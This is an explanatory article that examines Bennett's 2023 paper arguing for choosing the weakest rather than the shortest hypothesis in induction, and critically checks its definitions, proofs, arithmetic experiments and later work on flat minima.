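# Bennett's "The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest"

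## What the paper claims and how it defines weakness

*The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023) is a ten-page conference paper by Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University. It is about induction, which means inferring a rule from a limited set of examples that also covers unseen cases. Many rules usually fit the same examples, but only some also fit the new cases, so a learner needs a way to choose between them. Statisticians and computer scientists have long tended to favour the rule with the shortest description. Bennett argues for the "weakest" rule, the one that excludes the fewest possibilities, and summarises his advice as a razor: "explanations should be no more specific than necessary".

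The razor rests on the idea that every extra commitment in an explanation is one more thing that can turn out false. If two explanations account equally well for what a learner has seen, the less specific one rules out fewer of the remaining possibilities, so Bennett concludes that it is more likely to hold up. He supports this with a theorem and a small experiment in binary arithmetic. The theorem assumes that every task is equally likely and relies on a mathematical model of enactive cognition, the view that cognition consists in an organism's interactions with its surroundings. The paper states both conditions in footnotes.

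Bennett presented the paper at AGI-23, the sixteenth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, held in Stockholm in June 2023. The programme committee accepted 36 of 72 submissions, according to the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Hammer, Alirezaie and Strannegård, 2023). The paper is on pages 42–51, between two others by Bennett. Bennett posted four versions on the preprint server arXiv, the first on 30 January 2023 and the last on 11 April 2024, and noted in an early version that the conference had accepted the paper as a poster.

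The paper did not win either of the awards that profiles of Bennett mention. The Conversation's *Michael Timothy Bennett* lists a best paper award at the 2023 conference, and organism.earth's *Michael Timothy Bennett* adds one for 2024, but neither page names the winning paper. A notice from Bennett's research group confirms that the 2023 award was for best student paper and went to "Emergent Causality and the Foundation of Consciousness", the next paper in the same volume (MINT Lab's *Michael Bennett Wins AGI Best Student Paper (Again)*). For 2024, the AGI Society's *AGI-24 Conference Award Winners* lists "Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence".

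### The case for short hypotheses

Loosely stated, Occam's razor says to prefer the simpler of two theories when other things are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes two kinds of simplicity: elegance, which means having few and concise principles, and parsimony, which means having few kinds of entity. These often conflict. For example, postulating the unseen planet Neptune added an object to the solar system but kept the laws of motion simple. The entry also distinguishes the claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true from the milder claim that they are sensible to work with. Bennett measures elegance as length and disputes the claim that more elegant theories are more likely to be true.

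Jorma Rissanen turned the preference for simple theories into a working method in 1978 with the principle of minimum description length. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, summarise it broadly as the view that the best explanation of some data is the shortest description of that data. In Rissanen's first version, which *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) sets out, the length of a description is the length in bits of the theory plus the length in bits of the data when described with the theory's help. Suppose a string has a million digits, all ones except for three zeros. The theory "all ones" is very short, and describing the data then requires only a list of the three exceptions. A theory that included the exceptions would shorten the second part but lengthen the first. The sum thus trades simplicity against fit, and the method selects the theory with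 the smallest sum.

Ray Solomonoff had used shortness differently in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents his method as a compromise between Epicurus, who held that one should keep every theory consistent with the observations, and Occam, who would keep only the simplest. Solomonoff induction keeps every computer program whose output begins with the data seen so far and gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. It predicts the next symbol by combining all these programs according to their weights. Solomonoff proved that if some computable process generates the data, the predictions converge on the true probabilities, and the bound on their total squared error grows with the length of the shortest program for that process. No computer can carry out the method exactly,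 because some programs run forever without producing the data and no general procedure can decide which programs reproduce it.

Marcus Hutter extended this from predicting to acting. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that could be its environment and that agrees with its history of actions and perceptions. AIXI weights each program by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length, as Solomonoff did, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. Shorter programs therefore have more influence on what it does. Hutter gives what he considers strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", though it too is uncomputable.

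Bennett treats all this as one tradition. On the view he attacks, the ability to compress is a proxy for intelligence, because finding shorter representations is compression and generalising well is arguably what intelligence amounts to. His own rule selects a single hypothesis, so its direct rival is minimum description length. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) makes the same distinction between identifying one explanatory hypothesis and predicting with a mixture of many. His dispute with Solomonoff and Hutter has to be about the weights, since their methods never discard the weak hypotheses.

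Bennett also writes that the standing of compression "seems to have gone unchallenged". This is too strong, because philosophers have long disputed whether anything justifies a general preference for simplicity. Within machine learning, the statistician Cosma Shalizi objected in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) to the common idea that results about short classification rules explain or even prove Occam's razor. Bennett adds a specific replacement for compression, defined precisely enough to compute.

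### The definitions, in a language of two facts

The formal model begins with a set of states, each a complete way the world might be. A fact is anything true in some states and false in others (Bennett's term is "declarative program"). A learner can work with only finitely many facts, which make up its **vocabulary**. *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett, 2026), a later paper, describes the vocabulary as the distinctions a body can implement.

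Suppose a vocabulary contains two facts, p ("the switch is up") and q ("the lamp is on"). A **statement** is a set of facts from the vocabulary that are all true in at least one state. The switch can be up while the lamp is on, so this vocabulary yields four statements: {p}, {q}, {p, q} and the empty statement ∅, which asserts nothing.

The **extension** of a statement l is the set of all statements that contain it:

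Z_l = {b : l ⊆ b}

Here b ranges over the statements of the language. The extension of l contains every statement that can be formed by adding facts to l without contradiction, including l itself. The **weakness** of l is the number of statements in its extension, |Z_l|, and its **description length** is the number of facts it contains, |l|.

| Statement | Extension | Weakness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
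| ∅ | ∅, {p}, {q}, {p, q} | 4 | 0 |
| {p} | {p}, {p, q} | 2 | 1 |
| {q} | {q}, {p, q} | 2 | 1 |
| {p, q} | {p, q} | 1 | 2 |

This length is much simpler than Rissanen's. It measures only the hypothesis, not the length of the encoded data, and counts every fact equally. The paper has the learner maximise 1/|l|, which is undefined for the empty statement. Minimising |l| would rank all other statements the same way and also cover the empty one.

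A **task** consists of a set S of situations and a set D of correct decisions. Situations are statements, and a decision is any statement in the extension of a situation, so deciding means adding facts to the situation or leaving it as it is. In Bennett's chess example, the situation is a position on the board, a decision is a sequence of moves by both players from that position, and the correct decisions are the sequences that end with one particular player winning.

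Hypotheses are statements too. Writing Z_S for all the decisions available in the situations of S, a hypothesis h is **correct** for the task when

Z_S ∩ Z_h = D

Of the decisions available in the task's situations, a hypothesis must permit all the correct ones and no others.

Take the task with the single situation {p}, so S = {{p}}, in which both available decisions are correct: D = {{p}, {p, q}}. The switch is up, and the lamp may be on or may go unmentioned. Checking the four statements in turn:

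- ∅ permits everything, so within this situation it permits {p} and {p, q}. That is D, and ∅ is correct.
- {p} permits {p} and {p, q}. It is correct as well.
- {q} permits {p, q} but forbids {p}, so it fails.
- {p, q} also permits only {p, q}, and fails for the same reason.

The two remaining correct hypotheses are ∅, with weakness 4, and {p}, with weakness 2, so Bennett's rule selects ∅. The task gave no reason to require anything, and {p} requires the switch to be up only because it was up in the one situation observed.

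The outcome is less trivial if only {p, q} counts as correct in that situation, so that the lamp must be on. Then ∅ and {p} fail because both allow the decision that leaves the lamp off. The correct hypotheses are {q}, with weakness 2, and {p, q}, with weakness 1, so the rule picks {q}. This hypothesis keeps the examples' requirement that the lamp be on and drops the incidental fact about the switch, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by learning a rule.

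The choice between correct hypotheses matters only because the observed task is part of a larger one. A task is a **child** of another, its **parent**, when the parent includes all of the child's situations and at least one more, and every correct decision of the child is still correct in the parent. The learner knows the child completely and knows that some parent exists, but not which one. It scores each correct hypothesis for the child by a proxy, Bennett's term for a measure such as weakness or shortness, and chooses the one with the highest score. If that hypothesis is also correct for the parent, the learner has **generalised**.

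A parent of the first child task could add the situation {q}. If every decision available in the parent is correct, then D is {{p}, {q}, {p, q}}, and ∅ generalises while {p} fails because it forbids {q}. But if {q} is a wrong decision in the parent, {p} is correct and ∅ is too permissive. We therefore can't tell from a single example which hypothesis a learner should have chosen. That depends on how often each kind of parent occurs, which is why the assumption that tasks are equally likely matters so much.

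Bennett's later work also uses a less demanding standard, **compatibility**. A hypothesis is compatible with a later task if it permits every decision the task requires, even if it also permits others. ∅ is compatible with both parents just described, while {p} is compatible with only one.

The theory's terms have changed since 2023. The conference paper calls a correct hypothesis a "model", and later papers call it a "correct policy". In August 2026 Bennett renamed weakness "freedom", "because people hated the name weakness", but the count is the same. He also renamed w-maxing, his term for choosing the weakest correct hypothesis, to "free-maxing". He calls choosing the simplest one "simp-maxing".

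### Why a weak hypothesis need not be a simple one

In the language of p and q, the shortest correct hypothesis was also the weakest both times. Adding a fact to a statement always shrinks its extension, so whenever one hypothesis contains another, the shorter one is also weaker. If a vocabulary has n facts that can hold in any combination, a statement of length |l| has weakness 2^(n−|l|), so ranking hypotheses by weakness is the same as ranking them by shortness. The two rankings can differ only when some facts exclude others.

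A statement's weakness depends on what remains possible once the statement is accepted, not on how it is written down, so a short statement need not be weak. Bennett's example is "all things are blue crabs", which is five words long but rules out nearly everything anyone has ever observed. A long and complicated statement may also assert nothing, as a tautology does however many clauses it has.

To add the crab example to the small language, let r be the fact that all things are blue crabs. A world of nothing but crabs has no switches or lamps, so r is incompatible with both p and q, and adding r to the vocabulary gives only one new statement, {r}. It has length 1, like {p}. Its weakness is also 1, because no other fact can be added to it, so it is as restrictive as the longer {p, q}. If we add a fourth fact s that is compatible with p and q but not with r, the longer statement {p, q} becomes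 weaker than {r}, because s can be added to {p, q}, which raises its weakness to 2, while the weakness of {r} stays at 1.

In *The Wrong Razor* (2026), the principle has become a preference for "the weakest correct description rather than the shortest". The word "correct" is necessary because without it the principle would always favor ∅, which has the largest extension in any language and forbids nothing. The examples determine the minimum that a hypothesis must exclude, and weakness only ranks the hypotheses that meet this requirement.

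A statement's weakness also depends on the vocabulary of its language. Adding r raised the weakness of ∅ from 4 to 5 and left that of {p} at 2, though neither statement changed. Two learners with different vocabularies may therefore assign different weaknesses to what looks like the same hypothesis.

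## The proofs, and where they hold

Bennett's paper has three propositions. The first is that choosing the weakest correct hypothesis is sufficient to give a learner the best chance of generalising from a child task to its parent. The second is that this choice is also necessary. The third is that choosing the shortest hypothesis is neither sufficient nor necessary. All three assume that every task the vocabulary can express is equally likely.

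### Sufficiency

Two hypotheses that are correct for the child permit the same decisions in the child's situations, so they can differ only over statements of the language outside Z_S. The weaker hypothesis therefore permits more of those statements.

Bennett reasons that the parent could add any subset of the remaining statements to the list of correct decisions. If n statements remain, there are 2^n possible additions. A hypothesis h that permits m of the n statements permits everything in 2^m of those additions, and Bennett takes this share as the probability that h generalises:

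P(h generalises) = 2^m / 2^n

Each remaining statement that a hypothesis forbids halves the probability, so the weakest hypothesis always scores highest.

The language of p and q is small enough to check this by hand. In the earlier child task with the single situation {p}, the correct hypotheses are ∅ and {p}. The task's decisions are {p} and {p, q}, so two statements remain, ∅ and {q}. The hypothesis ∅ permits both, so the formula gives it a probability of 2²/2² = 1. The hypothesis {p} permits neither, so its probability is 2⁰/2² = 1/4.

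Of the two parents that add the situation {q}, one counts the decision {q} as wrong and the other counts it as correct:

| Correct decisions in the parent | ∅ correct | {p} correct | ∅ compatible | {p} compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p}, {p, q} | no | yes | yes | yes |
| {p}, {q}, {p, q} | yes | no | yes | no |

Each hypothesis is correct for exactly one parent, so if the two parents are equally likely, weakness makes no difference. The formula had put ∅ far ahead because it counts the 2^m additions that a hypothesis permits. It therefore measures compatibility, on which ∅ does rank first, but leaves out the wrong decisions that a correct hypothesis must also forbid.

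The tie holds in general because, once we fix the parent's situations, a hypothesis permits exactly one set of decisions in them, and it is correct only if that set is the parent's set of correct decisions. Every hypothesis that is correct for the child is therefore correct for exactly one parent per set of situations. If all pairs of situations and decisions are equally likely, all these hypotheses have the same chance of generalising. In the language of p and q, if any set of statements can serve as situations, the child task above has 21 parents, and ∅ and {p} are each correct for 7 of them.

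If compatibility replaces correctness, however, the conclusion of Proposition 1 is true in every language, even under this uniform draw. At least half of the parent's possible sets of situations include the empty statement, whose extension is the whole language. For each such set, a hypothesis is compatible with 2^m parents, so a weaker hypothesis, which has a larger m, is compatible with at least twice as many parents as a stronger one. The stronger hypothesis may be compatible with more parents for some of the other sets, but never with enough to make up the difference. In the example, ∅ is compatible with all 21 parents and {p} with 7.

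### The tie and the no-free-lunch theorems

In 1996 David Wolpert proved a similar result in machine learning, one of the well-known "no free lunch" theorems. If every possible target function is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same expected error rate on inputs outside the training set, because the training examples carry no information about the correct outputs for those inputs.

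A hypothesis in Bennett's model labels each unseen decision as permitted or forbidden. Tasks are drawn uniformly, so each label is right with probability one half, and permitting a decision is as risky as forbidding it. The risks differ under compatibility, which penalises only prohibitions.

How the choice should go under exact correctness depends on how many unseen decisions are correct. Suppose each one is correct with probability θ, independently of the others. A hypothesis that permits m of n unseen decisions gets all of them right with probability

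θ^m (1 − θ)^(n − m)

Each additional permission multiplies this by θ/(1 − θ), so weaker hypotheses do better when θ is above 1/2 and narrower ones do better when it is below. Uniform tasks correspond to θ = 1/2, where they do equally well. In arithmetic, θ is small because each sum has one right answer and many wrong ones.

Bennett concedes that another rule could beat weakness on "cherry-picked" pairs of child and parent tasks, but says that it would have to do worse over all tasks. But under exact correctness, the other rule would do equally well over all tasks. His abstract also states that no rule can match weakness on every task and beat it on at least one. This is true, but it is also true of every other rule for choosing among correct hypotheses, because all such rules do equally well over all tasks.

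Bennett then applies the formula to a learner that has seen no examples. Each hypothesis h has the prior probability 2^|Z_h| / 2^|L|, where |L| is the number of statements in the language. In the language of p and q, ∅ gets 1, {p} and {q} get 1/4 each, and {p, q} gets 1/8. Bennett says that the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements sum to one, and he defines two statements as mutually exclusive when neither contains the other. But {p} and {q} are the only such pair here, and their probabilities sum to 1/2. These numbers make sense as each hypothesis's chance of being compatible with a random set of demands, but not as shares of belief divided among rival hypotheses.

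### Necessity

Bennett's proof of Proposition 2 starts from the fact that a hypothesis correct for the parent must permit all the parent's correct decisions, so its extension must contain at least as many statements as there are such decisions. The weakest hypothesis is the most likely to have a large enough extension, and from this Bennett concludes that a learner must choose it to maximise the probability of generalising.

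Being large enough is necessary but not sufficient for being correct. In the table above, ∅ is large enough for both parents but correct for only one. {p} is large enough only for the first parent, and is correct for it. So ∅ is more likely than {p} to be large enough, but no more likely to be correct.

Taken literally, Proposition 1 is true and Proposition 2 is false. Every rule for choosing among the correct hypotheses is sufficient, so Proposition 1 gives no particular reason to prefer weakness, and Proposition 2 fails because no particular rule is necessary. Both propositions hold for compatibility, where a strictly weaker hypothesis always has a strictly higher chance of being compatible.

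### Length

Given the first two propositions, Proposition 3 needs only one task whose shortest correct hypothesis is not its weakest. Bennett's example uses eleven facts and lists six statements. The hypotheses to compare consist of the facts j, k and z, which have their own column here:

| Statement | Which of j, k and z it contains | Its other facts |
|---|---|---|
| First | j, k, z | a, b, c, d |
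| Second | k | b, c, d, e |
| Third | j | a, c, d, f |
| Fourth | j, k, z | b, d, e, g |
| Fifth | j, k | a, c, f, h |
| Sixth | j, k | e, f, g, h |

The situations are {a, b} and {e, b}. The first, second and fourth statements each contain one of these, so they are the available decisions, and the first and fourth are correct. Bennett gives {z} and {j, k} as the correct hypotheses. He says shortness selects {z} and weakness selects {j, k}.

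Bennett overlooks the hypothesis {j} in his example. It appears in the first and fourth statements and not in the second, so it is also correct. It is as short as {z}, and five of the six statements contain it, so it is weaker than both hypotheses he names. One of the shortest hypotheses is therefore the weakest, and the example shows at most that a learner might choose {z} when breaking the tie between {j} and {z}.

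The example works if a seventh statement, {e, b, c, j}, is added as an available but incorrect decision. This statement contains j, so the hypothesis {j} now permits a mistake, while the other two hypotheses are unaffected.

| Hypothesis | Length | Weakness as printed | Correct as printed | Correct after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {z} | 1 | 2 | yes | yes |
| {j} | 1 | 5 | yes | no |
| {j, k} | 2 | 4 | yes | yes |

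After the repair {z} is the only correct hypothesis of length 1, and no correct hypothesis is weaker than {j, k}.

The printed list is also not a complete language under the paper's definition, which requires every subset of a statement to be a statement. It omits the situation {a, b}, for example. A smaller example meets the full definition. Suppose there are four states, whose true facts are {m, x, y}, {t, x}, {t, y} and {x, y, u, w}, and the statements are all the subsets of these sets. The situations are {m, x, y}, where the only available decision is correct, and {t}, where every decision is wrong. A correct hypothesis must rule out t without ruling out the first situation. The shortest that does so is {m}, with weakness 4. The weakest is {x, y}, with weakness 5, because u and w can be added to it separately or together. The shortest correct hypothesis can therefore differ from the weakest,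 as Proposition 3 requires, although the printed example does not establish this.

### The repaired theorem

Bennett gave a new proof of sufficiency in his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025). He credits Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, with pointing out that he had miscounted the tasks, an error he calls significant. In August 2026 he wrote that the thesis had "repaired and restated the finite optimality result".

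The restated theorem has the same conclusion as Proposition 1, that choosing the weakest correct hypothesis maximises the probability of learning the parent from the child. It assumes that tasks are uniformly distributed, still defines correctness as an exact match, and adds the condition that at least one hypothesis correct for the child is also correct for the parent.

The new proof assigns each hypothesis a "policy task", the largest task whose correct decisions are exactly the hypothesis's extension. Any other task that the hypothesis solves is a child of this one, so Bennett looks for the hypothesis whose policy task has the most children. He then treats two tasks as equivalent if they have the same correct decisions because, he argues, they pursue the same goal in different circumstances. The final ratio is the same as in 2023, but 2^m is now the number of non-equivalent parents to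 which a hypothesis generalises.

The added condition does not break the tie. Of the 21 parents in the example, 8 have no correct hypothesis in common with the child. Setting them aside leaves 13, and ∅ and {p} are still each correct for 7, with one parent in common. Merging equivalent tasks breaks the tie in favour of ∅. The seven parents that {p} solves all have the same correct decisions, {p} and {p, q}, so they count as one task, while the seven that ∅ solves have three different sets of correct decisions and count as three.

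Merging equivalent tasks is hard to justify, because they can have different correct hypotheses. Suppose again that {p} and {p, q} are the correct decisions. If the situations are {p} and {p, q}, then ∅ is correct. If the situations are {p} and {q}, then ∅ is incorrect, because it permits {q}. In the merged count, ∅ still gets credit for the whole group because it solves one task in it.

Bennett also relies on the claim that a hypothesis correct for a parent task is correct for that parent's children. His definitions do not guarantee this, because a child can leave out decisions that its parent accepts, and a hypothesis that permits those decisions is then wrong for the child. For example, the hypothesis ∅ is correct for a task whose situations are {p} and {q} and in which every decision is correct. One child of that task has {p} as its only situation and {p, q} as its only correct decision.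 The hypothesis ∅ is wrong for this child because it also permits a decision that does not mention the lamp. The thesis also reprints the 2023 example against short hypotheses without including {j}.

Bennett defends the uniform distribution in the thesis as "eminently reasonable", since anything else would be an unnecessary assumption. But the result depends on what the distribution is uniform over. If all pairs of situations and decisions are equally likely, the correct hypotheses tie. If tasks with the same decisions count once, and solving one of them is enough, the weaker hypothesis wins in the example. Choosing between these counts also means assuming something about which futures a learner should expect.

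### From correct answers to future demands

Bennett kept the exact definition of correctness in several other papers, including *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024), written with Sean Welsh and Anna Ciaunica. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) again assumes uniformly distributed tasks and calls weakness the optimal proxy. *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* (2025), his two-page summary of the thesis, still describes maximising weakness as necessary and sufficient.

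Bennett changed his wording in 2026. In *Regret Is Weighted Forgetting*, he describes the 2023 result as optimality "under the maximally uninformative extension model". In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, he argues that weakness gives the best worst case under "exchangeable demands", meaning roughly that possible future requirements of the same size are equally likely.

The August 2026 paper has a theorem, its eighth, that states the compatibility result openly. A learner faces a number of contexts, such as prompts, and a hypothesis specifies which outputs it permits in each. If it permits a outputs in some context, there are 2^a − 1 nonempty sets of permitted outputs there. Multiplying these numbers over all contexts gives the hypothesis's freedom, the new name for weakness. In each context the learner has not seen, the future demands a nonempty set of outputs. All such sets are equally likely,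 and the demands in different contexts are independent. A hypothesis is compatible if it permits everything demanded:

P(compatible) = product over unseen contexts of (2^a − 1) / (2^N − 1)

Here a is the number of outputs permitted in the context and N is the total number of outputs. Among hypotheses that match the observed contexts exactly, this probability is proportional to freedom.

With three possible outputs and one unseen context, there are seven possible demands. A hypothesis is compatible with one of them if it permits one output, three if it permits two, and all seven if it permits all three. If the demanded set had to match the permitted set exactly, each hypothesis would succeed in one case out of seven, and they would tie again.

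Bennett acknowledges the restriction, noting that the theorem does not penalise additional outputs in unseen contexts and that exact correctness "would require a law that also states which outputs are forbidden". He also warns that a different pattern of demands can reverse the ranking. Suppose there are six possible outputs and four unseen contexts, and the future demand is for one output in one context, chosen at random. A hypothesis that permits six outputs in one context and one in each of the others is compatible with 9 of the 24 possible demands. A hypothesis that permits two outputs in every context is compatible with 8, even though it has more freedom over these contexts (81 against 63).

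This version of the theorem is sound. It applies when a learner is penalized for ruling out something it later needs but not for allowing too much. A learner that must also reject wrong answers needs another reason to prefer weak hypotheses.

### When narrow hypotheses win

When examples are drawn at random from the cases a rule covers, the data favour the narrower of two hypotheses that fit. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths, who study human learning with Bayesian models, set out this "size principle" in 2001. A rule that covers k cases gives each example a probability of 1/k and a set of n examples a probability of (1/k)^n, so the smaller rule's advantage grows with every example that fits both.

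Suppose someone draws the numbers 2, 8, 16 and 64 at random from an unknown set of whole numbers up to 100. The set could be the even numbers, of which there are 50, or the powers of two from 2 upwards, of which there are six. Bennett's razor would favour the even numbers as the less specific explanation, but the powers of two make these four draws about 4,800 times as probable, since (50/6)⁴ ≈ 4,823.

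The same reasoning can also support {p} in the switch-and-lamp language. Suppose the switch is up in all ten of ten situations. If a switch that no rule constrains would be up half the time, this run has probability 1/1,024 under ∅ and probability 1 under {p}. The inference depends on how the examples arise, since the run would be no evidence for {p} if an experimenter had looked only at cases with the switch up. Bennett's model does not specify how the child's situations reach the learner, so it gives such a coincidence no weight.

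## The experiments of 2023 and 2026

The valid version of the theorem covers learners that fail only by ruling out too much. Bennett's 2023 experiment was a harder test, because a hypothesis also failed if it permitted a wrong answer. It also used binary addition and multiplication rather than tasks drawn at random from all possible tasks. The results are therefore evidence regardless of the faults in the proofs.

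### Binary arithmetic

Each task contained 16 eight-bit strings, each with four bits of input followed by four bits of output. If we read the input as two two-bit numbers, 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 10 11 0101. Four input bits allow 16 combinations, so the strings cover the whole operation. The program deleted the bit at one position from every string, and the learner had to fill it in. The seven-bit strings were the situations, and the complete strings were the correct decisions.

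In each trial the program drew between 4 and 14 of the 16 cases at random as the child task. It then searched for the weakest and the shortest hypotheses that were correct for those cases, and listed every completion of the 16 situations that each one permitted. Bennett counted a hypothesis as generalising only if its list matched the 16 correct strings exactly. He ran between 75 and 256 trials per setting, with fewer for the larger child tasks because they took longer. The table gives the share of trials in which each hypothesis generalised, with 95% confidence intervals.

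| Operation | Cases shown | Weakest | Shortest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | .11 ± .039 | .10 ± .037 | 1.1 |
| Addition | 10 | .27 ± .064 | .13 ± .048 | 2.1 |
| Addition | 14 | .68 ± .106 | .24 ± .097 | 2.8 |
| Multiplication | 6 | .05 ± .026 | .01 ± .011 | 5.0 |
| Multiplication | 10 | .16 ± .045 | .08 ± .034 | 2.0 |
| Multiplication | 14 | .46 ± .061 | .21 ± .050 | 2.2 |

Bennett summarises these results by saying that the weakest hypothesis succeeded at 110–500% of the shortest one's rate. Both ends of that range come from the trials with six cases, where both hypotheses usually failed. The 110% figure compares .11 with .10, a difference well within the margin of error. The 500% figure compares .05 with .01, and the interval around .01 reaches zero. If that setting had 256 trials, the printed rates and intervals correspond to 12 successes against 2, and two more successes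 for the shortest hypothesis would have halved the ratio. With 10 or 14 cases, the intervals do not overlap and the ratio lies between 2.0 and 2.8, so a safer summary is that the weakest hypothesis succeeded two to three times as often.

Some of Bennett's later work also changes the meaning of the range. His thesis keeps the original wording, but *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* gives it as a "110 - 500% improvement", and in the abstract of his August 2026 paper, freedom beats minimum description length "by 110-500%". A 500% improvement would mean six times the rival's rate, but the table shows improvements of 10% to 400%.

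With 14 addition cases shown, two strings remain, each missing one bit. A learner who guessed both bits by coin toss would be right a quarter of the time, about as often as the shortest hypothesis generalised. The weakest hypothesis generalised in 68% of trials. With six cases shown, ten bits remain, and coin tosses would get them all right about once in a thousand attempts. The shortest hypothesis's rate of .10 was therefore far better than chance in that condition.

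Bennett also measured what share of the 16 correct strings each hypothesis permitted. For addition, the weakest hypotheses permitted an average of 75% with six cases and 98% with fourteen, while the shortest averaged 48% and 91%. This measure ignores wrong strings, so a hypothesis that permitted every string would score 100%. The exact-match rates are therefore better evidence.

The weakest hypothesis's advantage on exact matches must come from regularities in arithmetic and from the hypotheses available to the program, because the counting argument behind the theorem does not explain it. Only one bit is missing, so about half of the possible completions are correct, and at that proportion the formula for exact correctness favours neither weak nor narrow hypotheses.

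Bennett describes the possible statements as all the expressions about the eight bits that propositional logic can form. If the search had covered all of them, the weakest correct hypothesis for addition would have forbidden only the wrong completions of the example strings. It would have permitted both completions of every other string, so it would never have matched exactly. The program's weakest hypotheses did match in up to 68% of trials, so the program must have searched a narrower set. The experiment therefore supports weakness combined with a particular restriction on hypotheses, but it does not show how much each contributed.

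The shortest hypothesis, which Bennett's tables label "mdl", is also an incomplete stand-in for minimum description length. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* adds the length of the hypothesis to the length of the data encoded with its help. Bennett's program left out the length of the encoded data.

How much this matters depends on what counts as the data. If the learner is given the seven-bit strings and has to encode only the missing bits, a correct hypothesis usually determines those bits, and the second term vanishes. If it has to encode whole strings, permissive hypotheses require more bits. Picking one string out of 16 permitted strings takes 4 bits and picking one out of 128 takes 7, so ten examples take 40 bits under the narrower hypothesis and 70 under the broader one. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*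 points out the extreme case, in which a hypothesis that contains nothing leaves all the data to be spelled out literally. A full version of the method might have chosen different hypotheses from the ones that lost here.

Bennett has published his code under an open-source licence in *Technical Appendices* (2024), so others can rerun the experiment. No independent group appears to have published a replication.

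### Flat minima

Bennett ended the 2023 paper by proposing that researchers look for ways to maximise weakness in neural networks. He took this up in 2026, starting with a rival explanation of why some networks generalise better than others. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors on the training examples. A minimum of the loss is **flat** if small changes to the weights barely change the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply.

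The idea that flat minima generalise better comes from the tradition that Bennett opposes. As *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) recounts, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that a flat minimum takes less precision to specify than a sharp one. They concluded from the minimum description length principle that it should generalise better.

The best-known objection, from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), is that the same function can look flat or sharp depending on how the weights express it. For example, if a network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, changing these weights to 20 and 0.3 leaves every output the same, but with squared error the loss now curves 100 times as steeply along the last weight. In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, Bennett concludes that flatness cannot cause good generalisation, because it can be changed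 without changing any predictions. He proposes weakness as the real cause. For a neural network, he defines weakness as the volume of completions compatible with the learned function, so it depends on that function and not on how the weights encode it.

To compare the explanations, Bennett trained 100 networks with the same architecture and training procedure. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, weakness correlated with generalisation at ρ = .374 and sharpness correlated with it at ρ = −.226, while simplicity was not a significant predictor (p = .848). On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the correlation for weakness was .384, and simplicity also had some predictive value.

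These correlations are moderate. A value of .374 accounts for about 14% of the variation between networks. The negative correlation for sharpness means that flatter networks also tended to generalise better, as the older theory predicts. With 100 networks, a rough 95% interval runs from .19 to .53 for weakness and from .03 to .40 for flatness. These intervals overlap so much that the experiment gives only limited grounds for preferring weakness as a predictor.

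Bennett's other argument is about batch size, the number of examples a network processes before adjusting its weights. Earlier researchers had found that both sharpness and generalisation varied with batch size. On MNIST, Bennett found that the advantage of large batches shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 training examples to 0.02% with 60,000. He argues that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data is a confounder and not a cause. But by this argument weakness would not be a cause either, because any rule for choosing between hypotheses matters less as data accumulate. For example, a learner that had seen all 16 cases of binary addition would be right whichever correct hypothesis it chose.

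Other researchers have reached part of Bennett's conclusion without using his concept of weakness. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found that networks trained with common methods for reducing overfitting often reached sharper minima and could generalise better at those minima. They argue that the right degree of sharpness depends on the function a network must learn. In their artificial classification tasks, drawing a tighter boundary between the classes could increase sharpness even when the network generalised perfectly.

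However, *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) measures the curvature of the loss relative to how strongly each change in the weights affects the network's predictions. It proves that this quantity stays the same under smooth changes to the weights that preserve the function. In tests on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the measure tracked generalisation where ordinary sharpness did not. The tests used an approximation that is only roughly invariant, but the definition meets Bennett's objection in principle. To show that flatness is an illusion, he would have to compare weakness with a measure of this kind.

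Even a much stronger correlation would not establish a cause. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) makes this point about grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. A flatness score may rise during grokking without flatness causing the network to find the solution that generalises. The same caution applies to weakness, because Bennett compared finished networks and did not vary their weakness while holding everything else fixed.

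### Explorative Modeling

In August 2026 Bennett applied weakness, by then renamed freedom, to **Explorative Modeling**, a method for training generative models that Gladstone, Ji and Du had introduced earlier that year. Ordinary training compares one output from the model with one example and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. When many outputs would be acceptable, a model can do well by producing only a single common one. Explorative Modeling has the model produce K outputs for each example and updates it using only the closest. The other outputs are not penalized, so the model can produce more varied ones.

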